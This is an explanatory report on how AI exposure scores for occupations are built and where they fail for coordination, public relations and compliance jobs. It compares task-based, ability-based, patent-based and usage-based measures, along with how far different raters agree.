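# AI exposure scores and jobs whose output is hard to define

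## Exposure, displacement and jobs without a clear output

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) could speed up or perform. Most of these scores rest on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists each occupation's tasks. Researchers rate the tasks and average the ratings for each occupation. The best-known scores date from 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, in a project led by a team at OpenAI, counted a task as exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. They estimated that 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call this the most widely cited estimate of its kind in *AI Exposure Scores*.

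Exposure scores are now used well beyond economics journals. Lund and colleagues, at the research lab of the AI company Cohere, found the 2023 scores in analyses by universities, AI companies and governments, including studies of Denmark and the United Kingdom that first had to match American occupations to local ones. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has its own index. According to EUI's summary, *ILO working paper*, one job in four worldwide has some degree of exposure, and one in three in high-income countries. California's Employment Development Department helped create a tracker that relates unemployment claims to the exposure of the claimants' work. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column describing the tracker, warns that exposure scores "are not measurements; they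 are conjecture".

Policymakers mostly want to know who will lose work. Using exposure scores to predict this is hardest to justify for jobs whose value lies in coordinating other people's work, showing something to an audience, or satisfying a rule. These jobs produce nothing countable, so an observer can see every listed task done and still not know whether the job was done well.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

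AI exposure scores use a framework that labor economists developed for earlier machines, in which a job is a bundle of tasks and technology acts on the tasks. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used it in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* to explain how computers changed the demand for skills. Computers replaced people in tasks that follow explicit rules, and they made people more useful in non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. Most coordinators and publicists did mainly the second kind of work. Language models have changed which tasks are exposed, and writing, analysis and reasoning now rank as highly exposed, according to the ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026). The experts behind an influential pre-ChatGPT forecast had assumed these tasks would remain beyond automation.

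Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) turned the idea into a model in *Automation and New Tasks*. Their example is a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, marketing and sales. They order an industry's tasks from *N* − 1 to *N*, starting with those where people have the least advantage over machines. Machines do the tasks up to some point *I*, and people do the rest. Automation raises *I*. New kinds of work raise *N*, and the oldest tasks drop out of the range. In the simplest version of the model, workers' share of the industry's value added is *N* − *I*, and total pay is value added multiplied by that share.

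If automation cuts the workers' share of value added from 60% to 50%, value added has to grow by a fifth before total pay returns to its earlier level, and growth on that scale isn't guaranteed. Acemoglu and Restrepo single out the bad case, in which the replaced workers were low-paid and the machine is only slightly better than they were. New tasks work in the other direction. About half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks changed.

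Below, "displacement" means that fewer people are employed in a kind of work because AI does it, whether through layoffs or reduced hiring. Acemoglu and Restrepo use "displacement effect" differently, to describe machines taking over tasks, whatever happens to the workers.

### From a score to a lost job

Suppose a project coordinator writes a status report every Friday. The report is exposed if a language model could draft it in half the time. Adoption means the coordinator actually uses one. A productivity gain means the work is better or takes less time, including the time spent checking and correcting the draft. Displacement means the employer ends up with fewer coordinators.

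Each step from exposure to displacement can fail. A firm may find that the tool costs more than the hours it saves, especially where wages are low, or the client may forbid it. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) cites work by Massenkoff and McCrory that found large gaps between theoretical exposure and observed use in several occupations. Adoption does not guarantee a gain either. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes in its literature review that AI improves performance on tasks within its abilities and can reduce accuracy on tasks outside them. Even if the gain is real, workers may spend the spare hours on a second project or on longer reports.

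Some researchers therefore measure the steps separately. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, compares an exposure index with data on AI use and draws on a survey question about whether technology has removed some of the respondent's tasks. That question doesn't measure displacement, because the people who answer it still have jobs. The ILO concludes that exposure scores should not be used to forecast job losses. This is a sound rule for reading a single score, but only employment data can show whether high scores and job losses go together in practice.

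The link from tasks to employment also depends on how tightly a job's tasks are bundled. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". An employer can give one task from a weak bundle to AI and keep a narrower human job, but removing a task from a strong bundle costs more than it saves, so the job stays whole. Princeton's summary of a talk by Garicano lists three things that can hold a bundle together: the need to synchronize actions, knowledge that spills over from one task to another, and outcomes that no one can measure separately. His example is radiology, which the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected to lose its doctors and which is now hiring at record levels. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

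### Work without a countable product

The idea that some outcomes are hard to measure goes back further in the study of organizations. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that an organization can judge how well its people work by watching what they do or by measuring what they produce. Managers of a tin-can plant can rely on watching, because they understand the process completely and the right steps guarantee proper cans. A fashion boutique can rely on sales and markdowns, even though nobody can write rules for good buying. Neither method works in a corporate research laboratory, because no set of steps guarantees a discovery and a discovery's worth may take decades to appear. Such organizations rely instead on careful selection, long professional training and some ceremony.

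A job with unclear output falls in or near the laboratory's position in Ouchi's scheme. Outsiders cannot readily count or grade its results, so doing the listed tasks is not the same as delivering its value. An exposure score rates steps, so reading it as a forecast for the whole job assumes that the occupation works like Ouchi's tin-can plant, where completing the steps produces the output.

The value of a project coordinator's work is that other people's work fits together. The nearest O\*NET entry, reproduced in West Virginia University's *Project Management Specialists*, lists 20 tasks. Many consist of producing text or passing it on, such as status presentations, project plans, progress reports and project documents. Others, such as negotiating for resources or assigning duties, need someone people will listen to. Only one contains the word "coordinate". No task describes the result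 a client pays for, such as electricians arriving after the walls are up and before the plasterers. That result could hardly be a single task, since it depends on everyone's work at once.

Public relations specialists do signaling work, which is valuable for what it shows others about status, effort or quality. O\*NET describes the job as promoting or creating "an intended public image", and West Virginia University's *Public Relations Specialists* lists duties such as answering the media and planning programs that keep perceptions of an organization favorable. Press releases are easy to count, but valuing them would require knowing what the organization's reputation would have been without them.

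Compliance work is work that people do because a law, auditor, client or professional norm calls for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers* reports 436,400 US jobs in the occupation in 2025. O\*NET's definition, as given in Transfer Virginia's *Compliance Officers*, centers on licenses and permits but also includes other inspection and enforcement work "not classified elsewhere". The tasks that Virginia Career VIEW shows range from collecting license fees and giving road tests to helping auditors and verifying that a firm has documented its policies. A supervisor can count road tests, but nobody can count the violations that did not happen or tell which of them the officer prevented.

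That mixture is typical, so unclear output is more often a feature of parts of jobs than of whole jobs. The project specialist's budget estimate, for example, can be checked against the final bill. Technical jobs are mixed too. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, found that technical content increasingly appears in the same posting as coordination, documentation and compliance. The paper cautions that this pattern may be boilerplate, because coordination language is among the most formulaic in job ads. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) had eight language models score the tasks in UK Civil Service job descriptions. Exposure varied substantially within roles as well as between them, and an occupation's average score does not show this variation.

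A job can be useful even when its output is unclear. Ouchi's example is the general hospital, where teamwork and ambiguity make it nearly impossible to evaluate each person's contribution precisely, yet the hospital still needs its nurses. David Graeber's "bullshit jobs", his term for work that the people who do it consider pointless, are a separate issue, because their output can be easy to count. A clerk may, for example, process a measurable number of forms that nobody needs.

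### Three ways a score can be wrong

For jobs like these a score can be too high, too low or unstable. The three errors call for different evidence.

An exposure score is too high when a model can do a job's listed tasks but the job's value lies elsewhere. For example, a model may easily draft all of a coordinator's documents, while the coordinator's value comes from noticing that a supplier is being evasive about a date. Eloundou and her co-authors acknowledged that it is unclear how far occupations break down into tasks, and wrote that if the breakdown misrepresents most work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, criticizes treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the exposed items, because the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear.

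Showing that a score is too high would require high-scoring jobs in which people use AI heavily and save real time, but employment still keeps pace with employment in similar, lower-scoring jobs. Data on use are essential because steady employment alone could also mean that firms have not yet adopted the tools. The data should also separate senior from junior staff. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a theoretical paper, shows that bundling can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task, so the number of project managers could hold steady while their assistants' jobs disappear.

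An exposure score understates the risk to a job when a model cannot do the job's tasks but the need for them goes away. The ILO's example is the typewriter mechanic, whose work disappeared because offices stopped using typewriters, not because machines took over the repairs. Coordination looks vulnerable in the same way, because much of it consists of carrying context from one person to the next. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* includes a case in which AI only reduces the loss of context, and employers then redraw jobs without automating anything. If one person with an AI tool can do what used to take a team of six, the team's coordinator is no longer needed, however low the score for negotiating and resolving disputes. Strictly speaking, this is not displacement, because the job disappears without AI ever doing the coordinator's work.

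Evidence that AI displaces these jobs indirectly would be a fall in employment in jobs with low exposure scores, whose holders make little use of AI, after the team, report or rule they served had gone. The fall would have to follow closely, because ordinary cost-cutting can produce the same pattern. The ILO also describes spillovers from highly exposed professions, such as accountants and paralegals, into auditing, compliance, office administration and project coordination. This is weaker support because the spillovers come mainly from displaced workers competing for neighboring jobs, which makes those jobs harder to get but does not necessarily reduce their number.

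A score is unstable when raters cannot agree on it. One of the project specialist's tasks is to confer with project personnel "to identify and resolve problems". One rater may picture a chatbot that collects complaints and proposes fixes, and another a tense conversation in a corridor. Both readings are reasonable. Lund and colleagues report a replication of the 2023 method in which language models disagreed most about supervisory roles and about occupations that combine cognitive and physical work. To test whether scores are less stable for jobs whose output is hard to define, researchers can give different raters the same task list and instructions, then check whether scores vary more for coordinators, publicists and compliance officers than for workers such as proofreaders.

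If a score overstated the exposure of every coordination job by the same amount, an economist could correct for it. That correction isn't possible when scores differ without a consistent pattern, and two studies of the same workers could reach opposite conclusions only because they used different scores. Agreement between raters wouldn't show that a score is accurate either, since raters who use the same checklist can agree on a number that is too high.

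## How an exposure score is calculated

The best-known exposure scores are based on the task list in the O\*NET database. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses version 27.2, which has 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Each task belongs to a single occupation. O\*NET also links many tasks to one or more of 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more generic and can apply to several occupations.

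To score compliance officers, raters have to work with the tasks on O\*NET's *Compliance Officers* page. It lists 16: six core, six supplemental and four new ones that have no ratings yet. According to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, a core task has a relevance of at least 67% and an average importance rating of at least 3.0. Supplemental tasks miss one of those cutoffs. Issuing licenses is supplemental even though it has the highest importance rating on the page. Every supplemental task is rated at least as important as the lowest-rated core task, so all six must have missed the relevance cutoff, presumably because many people with this job title don't do them.

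The job titles on the page are mostly licensing jobs, such as driver examiner and motor vehicle clerk. The tasks closest to corporate compliance are among the four unrated ones. O\*NET has a separate occupation, *Compliance Managers*, for people who advise management and take confidential reports from employees. A researcher who looks up "compliance officer" to learn about a bank's compliance department will get a score that mostly describes people who issue licenses.

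### Labels and raters

Raters using the 2023 rubric imagine a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and a language model. The model can take in about 2,000 words at a time and knows nothing about the past year. Each task then gets a label:

- **E0 (no exposure):** the model could not halve the time the task takes at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
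- **E1 (direct exposure):** the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, could cut the time by at least half at equal quality.
- **E2 (exposure with added software):** the model alone might not be enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would be, for example a tool that searches the firm's own records. The paper's analyses also put tasks that need image capabilities in this group.

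Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% time-saving threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because annotators could interpret it easily and because they expected the fastest adoption where the savings were large. Under this threshold, a tool that cuts the time a task takes by 45% counts the same as one that saves no time.

One of the rubric's worked examples is close to coordination work. The activity "Negotiate purchases or contracts" is labeled E2 on the grounds that each party could write down its point of view and let a model resolve the dispute, although many people would have to accept the new tools. But negotiating also involves a lot of human interaction, which would make it E0, so a rater could defend either label.

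The authors labeled the activities that clearly required physical work. Contract annotators, who had previously reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, labeled the other activities and some of the tasks. They mostly did not know which occupation an activity came from, which caused some odd results. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who e-mails a confirmation. GPT-4 labeled every task and was given the occupation with each one. The authors had tuned its prompt so that its labels would agree with a sample of their own.

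People and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. But each gave the label to only about one task in seven, so two raters choosing at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time, nearly always because both said no. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels was only 0.22. These figures imply that both gave the label to the same 5% or so of tasks, about a third of the tasks each had labeled E1. Agreement was much better when E2 tasks were also counted (a correlation of 0.65), and averaging over whole occupations reduces the noise further. A slightly different prompt lowered the median occupation's score from 0.34 to 0.24.

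Eloundou and colleagues noticed that raters got "stuck" on certain tasks, though they didn't study the disagreements rigorously. Using AI for some of these tasks, such as meetings and negotiations, would require several people to change their habits. Others are subject to a rule or norm that calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy. Coordination and compliance jobs include many tasks of both kinds.

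### Alpha, beta and zeta

For each occupation, the authors compute the share of tasks with each label and combine the shares in three ways:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Alpha is meant as a lower bound and zeta as an upper bound. Beta, the paper's default, gives E2 tasks half weight because someone still has to invest in the software. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, still uses GPT-4's beta ratings as its main measure of exposure to language models.

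Suppose a compliance officer has ten equally weighted tasks. A rater gives E1 to the four that are mostly writing: reports, letters to applicants, warnings to violators and records of complaints. Four more get E2 because they need access to documents or current information: checking applications against records, following pending rule changes, helping auditors and verifying that policies are in place. Visiting premises and serving as a confidential contact for employees get E0. Alpha is then 4/10 = 0.4, beta is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and zeta is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

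In most of the paper's occupation-level results, core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones. The officer's labels stay the same in each row below, and only the weights change.

| Weighting | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| E1 tasks core, the rest supplemental | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| E1 tasks supplemental, the rest core | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A beta of 0.6 doesn't mean that a model could take over 60% of the officer's hours, because the weights ignore how long each task takes. Occupations with the same beta can also have different mixes of labels. One made up entirely of E2 tasks has a beta of 0.5, and so does one that is half E1 and half E0, though a chatbot alone would help little with the first and a lot with the second. Weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings didn't significantly change the authors' results, but they admit that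 leaving importance out gives some odd scores, such as a fairly high one for barbers.

Headline figures depend far more on the choice of summary than on the weights. In the 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs*, about 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by a model with a simple interface. The share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included. Most of the exposure in the well-known estimates therefore comes from software that raters imagined.

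Human raters gave public relations specialists, one of the jobs this report covers, a beta of 80.6%, the fourth highest of any occupation.

### Two firms, one score

Suppose the officer with a beta of 0.6 works for a food importer whose operations director reads every report and stops a shipment when something looks wrong. A second officer has the same ten tasks but works for an importer where nobody reads the reports. Both officers have an alpha of 0.4, a beta of 0.6 and a zeta of 0.8, because the calculation doesn't depend on what happens to a report after it is written.

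The two employers face quite different decisions, though. If a model halves the writing time at the first firm, the director might want more inspections, or might have one officer cover two sites. At the second firm, a model could write all the reports without any reader objecting. But that firm could have stopped producing them years ago and hasn't, so somebody may need them to exist. Predicting what happens to either job requires information about the firm that occupational scores don't contain.

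When output is hard to define, the first problem is the rubric's phrase "equal quality". In a footnote to the rubric's summary, Eloundou and colleagues define quality as equivalent if a third party, typically the recipient, "would not notice or care" about the model's help. This works well for a translated leaflet, since readers notice bad sentences. But a compliance report that is fluent, properly formatted and wrong about the one supplier that matters would still pass, because the director may not find out for a year. In the second firm nobody reads the report, so any report passes. Taken literally, the definition is more lenient when output is harder to judge, so scores for such work will tend to be too high.

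The full rubric, printed in the paper's appendix, uses the phrase "equivalent quality" without defining it, so raters working from that text had to supply their own standard. It is hard to know how many took the phrase literally. One rater might imagine work for a demanding director and another might imagine work that will only be filed away, and they would then disagree for reasons unrelated to AI. For a task like proofreading, most people would imagine much the same standard.

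The task list also leaves out work that nobody writes down as a task. For compliance officers, O\*NET rates the importance of "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others" at 60 out of 100. But that rating is in a separate part of the entry, and none of the 16 tasks mentions negotiating or settling a dispute, so the rating doesn't affect the score.

The weights of the listed tasks add up to one, so leaving a task out amounts to assuming that it is as exposed as the average task on the list. If the officer also spends time persuading a reluctant warehouse manager to cooperate, and a rater would call that E0, adding it as an eleventh task lowers beta from 0.6 to 0.55. If this unwritten work deserves as much weight as all ten listed tasks together, beta falls to 0.3. Omissions can also make a score too low, because a model with access to the firm's e-mail might do some unwritten work well,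 such as remembering who promised what to whom.

### Scores from abilities and patents

Other researchers have built exposure scores without asking whether a model can do a task. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, score the human abilities that a job requires. They took ten applications of AI, including translation, image recognition and strategy games, and 52 abilities from O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Crowd workers rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding up the ten ratings for ability *j* gives its exposure, A*ⱼ*. The AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) score of occupation *k* is a weighted average over the abilities:

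AIOE*ₖ* = Σ*ⱼ* (A*ⱼ* × L*ⱼₖ* × I*ⱼₖ*) / Σ*ⱼ* (L*ⱼₖ* × I*ⱼₖ*)

L*ⱼₖ* is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation, and I*ⱼₖ* is how important it is. The published scores are standardized, so a positive score means above-average exposure and does not measure a share of tasks.

*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), by the same authors, presents a version of the index that counts only language modeling, one of the original ten applications. Telemarketers scored highest, followed by a long run of university teachers. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. Since dropping applications such as game-playing and image recognition made so little difference, the index probably reflects something broader than what a particular AI system can do, such as the divide between desk work and physical work.

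An ability-based score needs no standard of quality, but it treats every use of an ability alike. Nurski and Ruer's *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market* (2024) compares ability-based and task-based scores for primary school teachers. Oral expression is the teacher's most important ability and has a language-model exposure of 0.91. The ILO's task-based scores, which GPT-4 assigned, give 0.60 to preparing lesson plans and only 0.15 to keeping discipline in the classroom, although a teacher does much of both with words. Nurski and Ruer prefer task-based scores for judging effects on jobs. For a project coordinator, whose work is mostly talking and writing, an ability index would likewise not distinguish a routine update from a conversation that rescues the schedule.

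The abilities a job requires can also affect its score in ways that have little to do with what the job produces. Accountants are in the 99th percentile of the AIOE and mathematical technicians in the 68th, though both need similar levels of cognitive skill. Felten and colleagues attribute the gap to the other abilities the jobs require, which are mostly sensory for accountants and more often physical for technicians.

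Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2019) measures exposure by the overlap between the text of patents and the text of job tasks. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* reports that this involved 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 patents. For example, a patent for software that verifies documents would raise the exposure of the task of verifying documents. Patents describe what inventors say their machines do, but the machines may not do it well, and inventors have little reason to write about tasks such as calming down a supplier.

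Webb's measure has one advantage for predicting job loss because he tested the method on past technologies. Occupations it rated as highly exposed to software and industrial robots later lost employment and pay, and Webb used the size of those effects to predict the effects of AI. His prediction depends on AI affecting employment the way software and robots did. That is a bigger assumption for publicists and compliance officers than for welders, because their output is harder to count.

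### Caveats and later use

Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when employers would adopt language models, and their definition of exposure covers technology that helps workers as well as technology that replaces them. They wrote that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity or automation, because social, economic and regulatory factors also affect the outcome. They acknowledged that their annotators knew a lot about language models and came from a narrow range of occupations, and that good labels would require people who do the jobs or know them in depth.

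Their most serious caveat is that jobs may not break down into tasks at all, for several reasons. Competent work may depend on tacit skills that a task list leaves out. A single task may contain parts that differ in exposure. For example, "evaluate applications" includes both reading a form and sensing that the applicant is hiding something. Some tasks also depend on earlier ones. An officer has to look around a warehouse before writing an honest report on it, and halving the writing time doesn't shorten the visit. Economists who model work as a sequence of steps start from this dependence between tasks, which matters most for coordination jobs.

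One argument for the scores is that they follow plausible patterns. Exposure rises with the importance of writing and programming in an occupation, and earlier measures of automation and AI, together with wages, explain between 60% and 72% of the variation in the new scores. But those earlier measures also rely on O\*NET's job descriptions, so they can share its omissions. These omissions matter much less for jobs like proofreading, where the listed tasks cover nearly the whole job.

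Lund and colleagues found that later research and policy work using the scores often left out these caveats. They group the omitted limits under time, geography and the nature of work, and argue that each makes the others worse. On time, they estimate from an index of AI capabilities that the best models improved by about 26% in the three years after the scores appeared. The rubric's 2,000-word limit and its ban on recent facts are long out of date, and some researchers have started to relabel the tasks. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), for example, keeps the four original classes and redefines them for AI agents. On geography, the Danish study that used the scores had to drop every occupation without a clean match in the international classification. Some later work uses the scores indirectly, including a 2026 analysis listed by Lund and colleagues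 that relies on them only through two other papers, so its readers are two steps away from the original warnings.

The definition of exposure can change when other papers describe it. The rubric concerns how much time a person would save with access to a model. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) instead says the ratings show whether a model could complete a task as well as an average worker in half the time. Lund and colleagues similarly summarize the question as whether GPT-4 can perform economically valuable tasks. These descriptions make an estimate of time saved look more like a forecast of displacement.

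Some users of exposure scores repeat the warnings that come with them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* states that beta is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics released its own ranking, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which combines theoretical scores with data on use. TechInformed reports that the bureau warns against reading the categories as forecasts of employment or worker replacement. For example, customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" category, but the bureau expects employment to fall by 5% in the first occupation and grow by nearly 4% in the second by 2035.

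## How far different exposure scores agree on office and management jobs

Most studies of AI and jobs rely on the labels that GPT-4 gave to O\*NET's tasks in 2023. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same rubric and tasks to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another. One pair of models agreed on only 57% of the task labels, and no pair agreed on more than 73%.

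Published accounts disagree about the range "14% to 51%", which often appears next to this result. Yin's opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), uses it for the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". But the paper's abstract describes a gap in mean exposure, and *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) gives the lowest and highest means as 0.14 and 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference, so the range describes mean exposure. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports a wider range, 3% to 51%, for the share of occupations that the models rate as high-risk.

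Two raters whose average scores are 0.37 apart must label at least roughly 37% of tasks differently, because changing a label moves a task's score by at most 1. The models also rank the tasks in different orders, which is a more serious problem than a gap in averages alone. Yin told the university that their rankings "barely correlate with each other".

Yin and her co-authors also used each set of scores in the same statistical comparison of employment in more and less exposed work. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the rater. For counties, the comparison found a statistically significant loss of employment with one set of scores and a gain too small to distinguish from chance with another. In her opinion piece, Yin describes these county results as predicting losses and gains, which is slightly too strong because the true gain may be zero.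 Still, a researcher with only one set of scores could have published a finding of job losses that would not have appeared with a different rater.

### Managers and supervisors

Business Today (2026) reports that management jobs were among those the models disagreed on most. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that Claude rated occupations from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. The models also disagreed on analysts such as economists, whom GPT-4 rated 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%.

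The newspaper suspects that the models interpret the question differently. As with negotiating, the rubric allows more than one answer. For the task of giving instructions to an employee, a rater could choose E1 because a model can write the instructions in seconds, or E0 because a supervisor has to make sure the employee has understood.

In most occupations, averaging the task scores would partly cancel out odd readings of single tasks. Averaging helps less with managers because so many of their tasks have the same form, such as assigning, directing, reviewing or resolving something. A rater who reads one of these tasks as paperwork will probably read the others that way too, which shifts the whole occupation's score.

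### Agreement between other raters

Other comparisons range from close agreement to almost none. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* rates how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each task by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) uses language models to rate cognitive properties of tasks that surveys do not record. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* rescored the tasks in 10,000 UK vacancies with older versions of two of its models, and *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) compared three models' scores for Chinese occupations.

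| Raters | What they scored | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash | O\*NET tasks, feasibility of reinforcement learning | 0.87–0.90 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet | 114 tasks, cognitive properties | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini and either Claude model | the same 114 tasks | 0.31–0.41 |
| Two current models from different providers | UK public-sector roles, exposure | 0.68 |
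| Older and newer versions of Llama | UK public-sector roles, exposure | 0.54 |
| Older and newer versions of Nova Lite | UK public-sector roles, exposure | 0.36 |
| GLM, InternLM and GPT-4 | Chinese occupations, detailed categories | 0.19–0.29 |
| GLM, InternLM and GPT-4 | Chinese occupations, 63 broader categories | 0.31–0.59 |

Agreement improves when researchers average over broader groups, as in the Chinese figures. A new version of a model can differ from its predecessor more than from a competitor's product, so agreement doesn't depend only on who made the model. It also seems to depend on the question raters are asked. They may find it easier to judge whether a task has some way to tell a good result from a bad one, which reinforcement learning needs, than to judge "equal quality".

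All three raters in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* rank office and administrative support second, behind computer and mathematical occupations. But the office category consists largely of clerks and secretaries, whose work leaves records that someone can check. Close agreement about them is therefore weak evidence that a score for a project manager is reliable.

### Scores that track cognitive work

Two scores can also agree because they share a flaw. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares the ability-based AIOE index, the 2023 GPT-4 scores and Webb's patent measure across 773 occupations. The AIOE and the GPT-4 scores were built in quite different ways but have a correlation of 0.86. However, an index of how much cognitive ability an occupation needs, which includes no information about AI, has a correlation of 0.85 with the AIOE and 0.70 with the GPT-4 scores.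 By itself, that index would account for about 72% of the variation in the AIOE and 49% in the GPT-4 scores. Both scores also tend to fall as a job's manual demands rise, with correlations of −0.91 and −0.83.

Rai regards this as a failure of construct validity, meaning that the scores don't measure what they are named for. In Rai's view, they mostly measure cognitive work rather than AI exposure. A single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation in the AIOE's ten AI applications, which would explain why cutting the index down to language modeling barely changed it. Both scores are higher in better-paid occupations, but that association reverses once Rai controls for cognitive content.

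Language models do cognitive work, so a good measure of exposure to them should correlate with how cognitive a job is. But this correlation makes it hard to tell whether AI caused a fall in pay or hiring in high-scoring occupations, because something else may have affected desk jobs in general. The problem is worse for coordinators, publicists and compliance managers, because a score that mostly separates desk jobs from manual jobs will put them all near the top, whatever they contribute.

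Eloundou and colleagues reported that the AIOE was mostly unrelated to their scores, which seems to contradict Rai's 0.86. The results differ because Eloundou and colleagues entered the AIOE into a regression with several other measures, including exposure to software and routine cognitive work, so their result only concerns what the AIOE adds to those. It adds very little, as one would expect if the measures share the same cognitive content.

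Webb's patent measure is practically uncorrelated with the other two scores (0.03 and −0.03) and only weakly related to cognitive content (0.13). It may differ because it measures AI better than the others or because it measures something about patents, and Rai does not test its own validity.

### Scores from records of use

Researchers can avoid some of these judgments by looking at what people do with AI. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory combine O\*NET's task list and the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude, the company's model. They call the result observed exposure. As Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write it out, each task *i* gets the value

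r*ᵢ* = [use*ᵢ* ≥ 100] × [β*ᵢ* ≥ 0.5] × a*ᵢ*

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first condition is at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, and the second is that the task is at least partly exposed in the 2023 ratings. The last term, a*ᵢ*, runs from 0.5 to 1 and is higher when people hand the task over to Claude than when they work on it with Claude. An occupation's score is the average of these values, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long each task takes.

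The compliance officer in the earlier example has ten equal tasks, of which four are E1, four are E2 and two are E0. If Claude users often do the four writing tasks, with an a*ᵢ* of 0.8, and one of the E2 tasks, with an a*ᵢ* of 0.5, observed exposure is (4 × 0.8 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.37, compared with a beta of 0.6. One of the E0 tasks is serving as a confidential contact for employees. Even if thousands of officers asked Claude how to answer a worried colleague, the second bracket would still set that task to zero.

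Only 3% of recorded Claude use falls on tasks with a beta of zero, so this filter discards little overall. But it lets a 2023 opinion about human interaction override evidence of use, and that opinion is least reliable for managers' tasks.

The more common problem is lack of evidence. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match have a value above zero. Anthropic reports that language models could theoretically help with 90% of the tasks in office and administrative occupations, by the 2023 ratings. A zero may mean that nobody uses AI for a task, that adoption is slow, or that people use another company's product for it. Lawyers, for instance, often rely on specialized legal services that Anthropic cannot see.

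#### Who is on the platform

Massenkoff and McCrory tested observed exposure against the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Occupations one standard deviation higher in observed exposure had projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower over the decade. The 2023 scores alone did not predict the projections. This support is limited because the test compares one forecast with another.

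Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that much of the fit comes from who uses Claude. They divide each occupation's share of a platform's conversations by its share of employment. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US jobs, a ratio of about 9. The ratio for food preparation workers is about 0.08. Office and administrative occupations are also overrepresented, as are business and financial occupations. A score based on conversations therefore reflects both how useful AI is for a job and how many people in that job have signed up.

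Dividing the scores by these ratios reduces the association with projected growth by about 45%, from 0.70 to 0.38 points. This correction also moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top of the ranking, replacing statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Office clerks rise 132 places.

The correction is somewhat suspect, though, because the new top-ranked occupations are all very large. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that applying the same step to raw conversation shares would return only employment shares. Some of the clerks' rise may therefore reflect how many clerks there are.

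Other comparisons show disagreements that are harder to dismiss. Projected growth is 1.50 points lower per standard deviation of exposure when Microsoft Copilot's data replace the original score, but 1.74 points higher with ChatGPT's data and 1.67 points higher with a national survey of workers' AI use. The size of the estimated effect on actual employment also varies by a factor of 1.9 across ten versions of the score.

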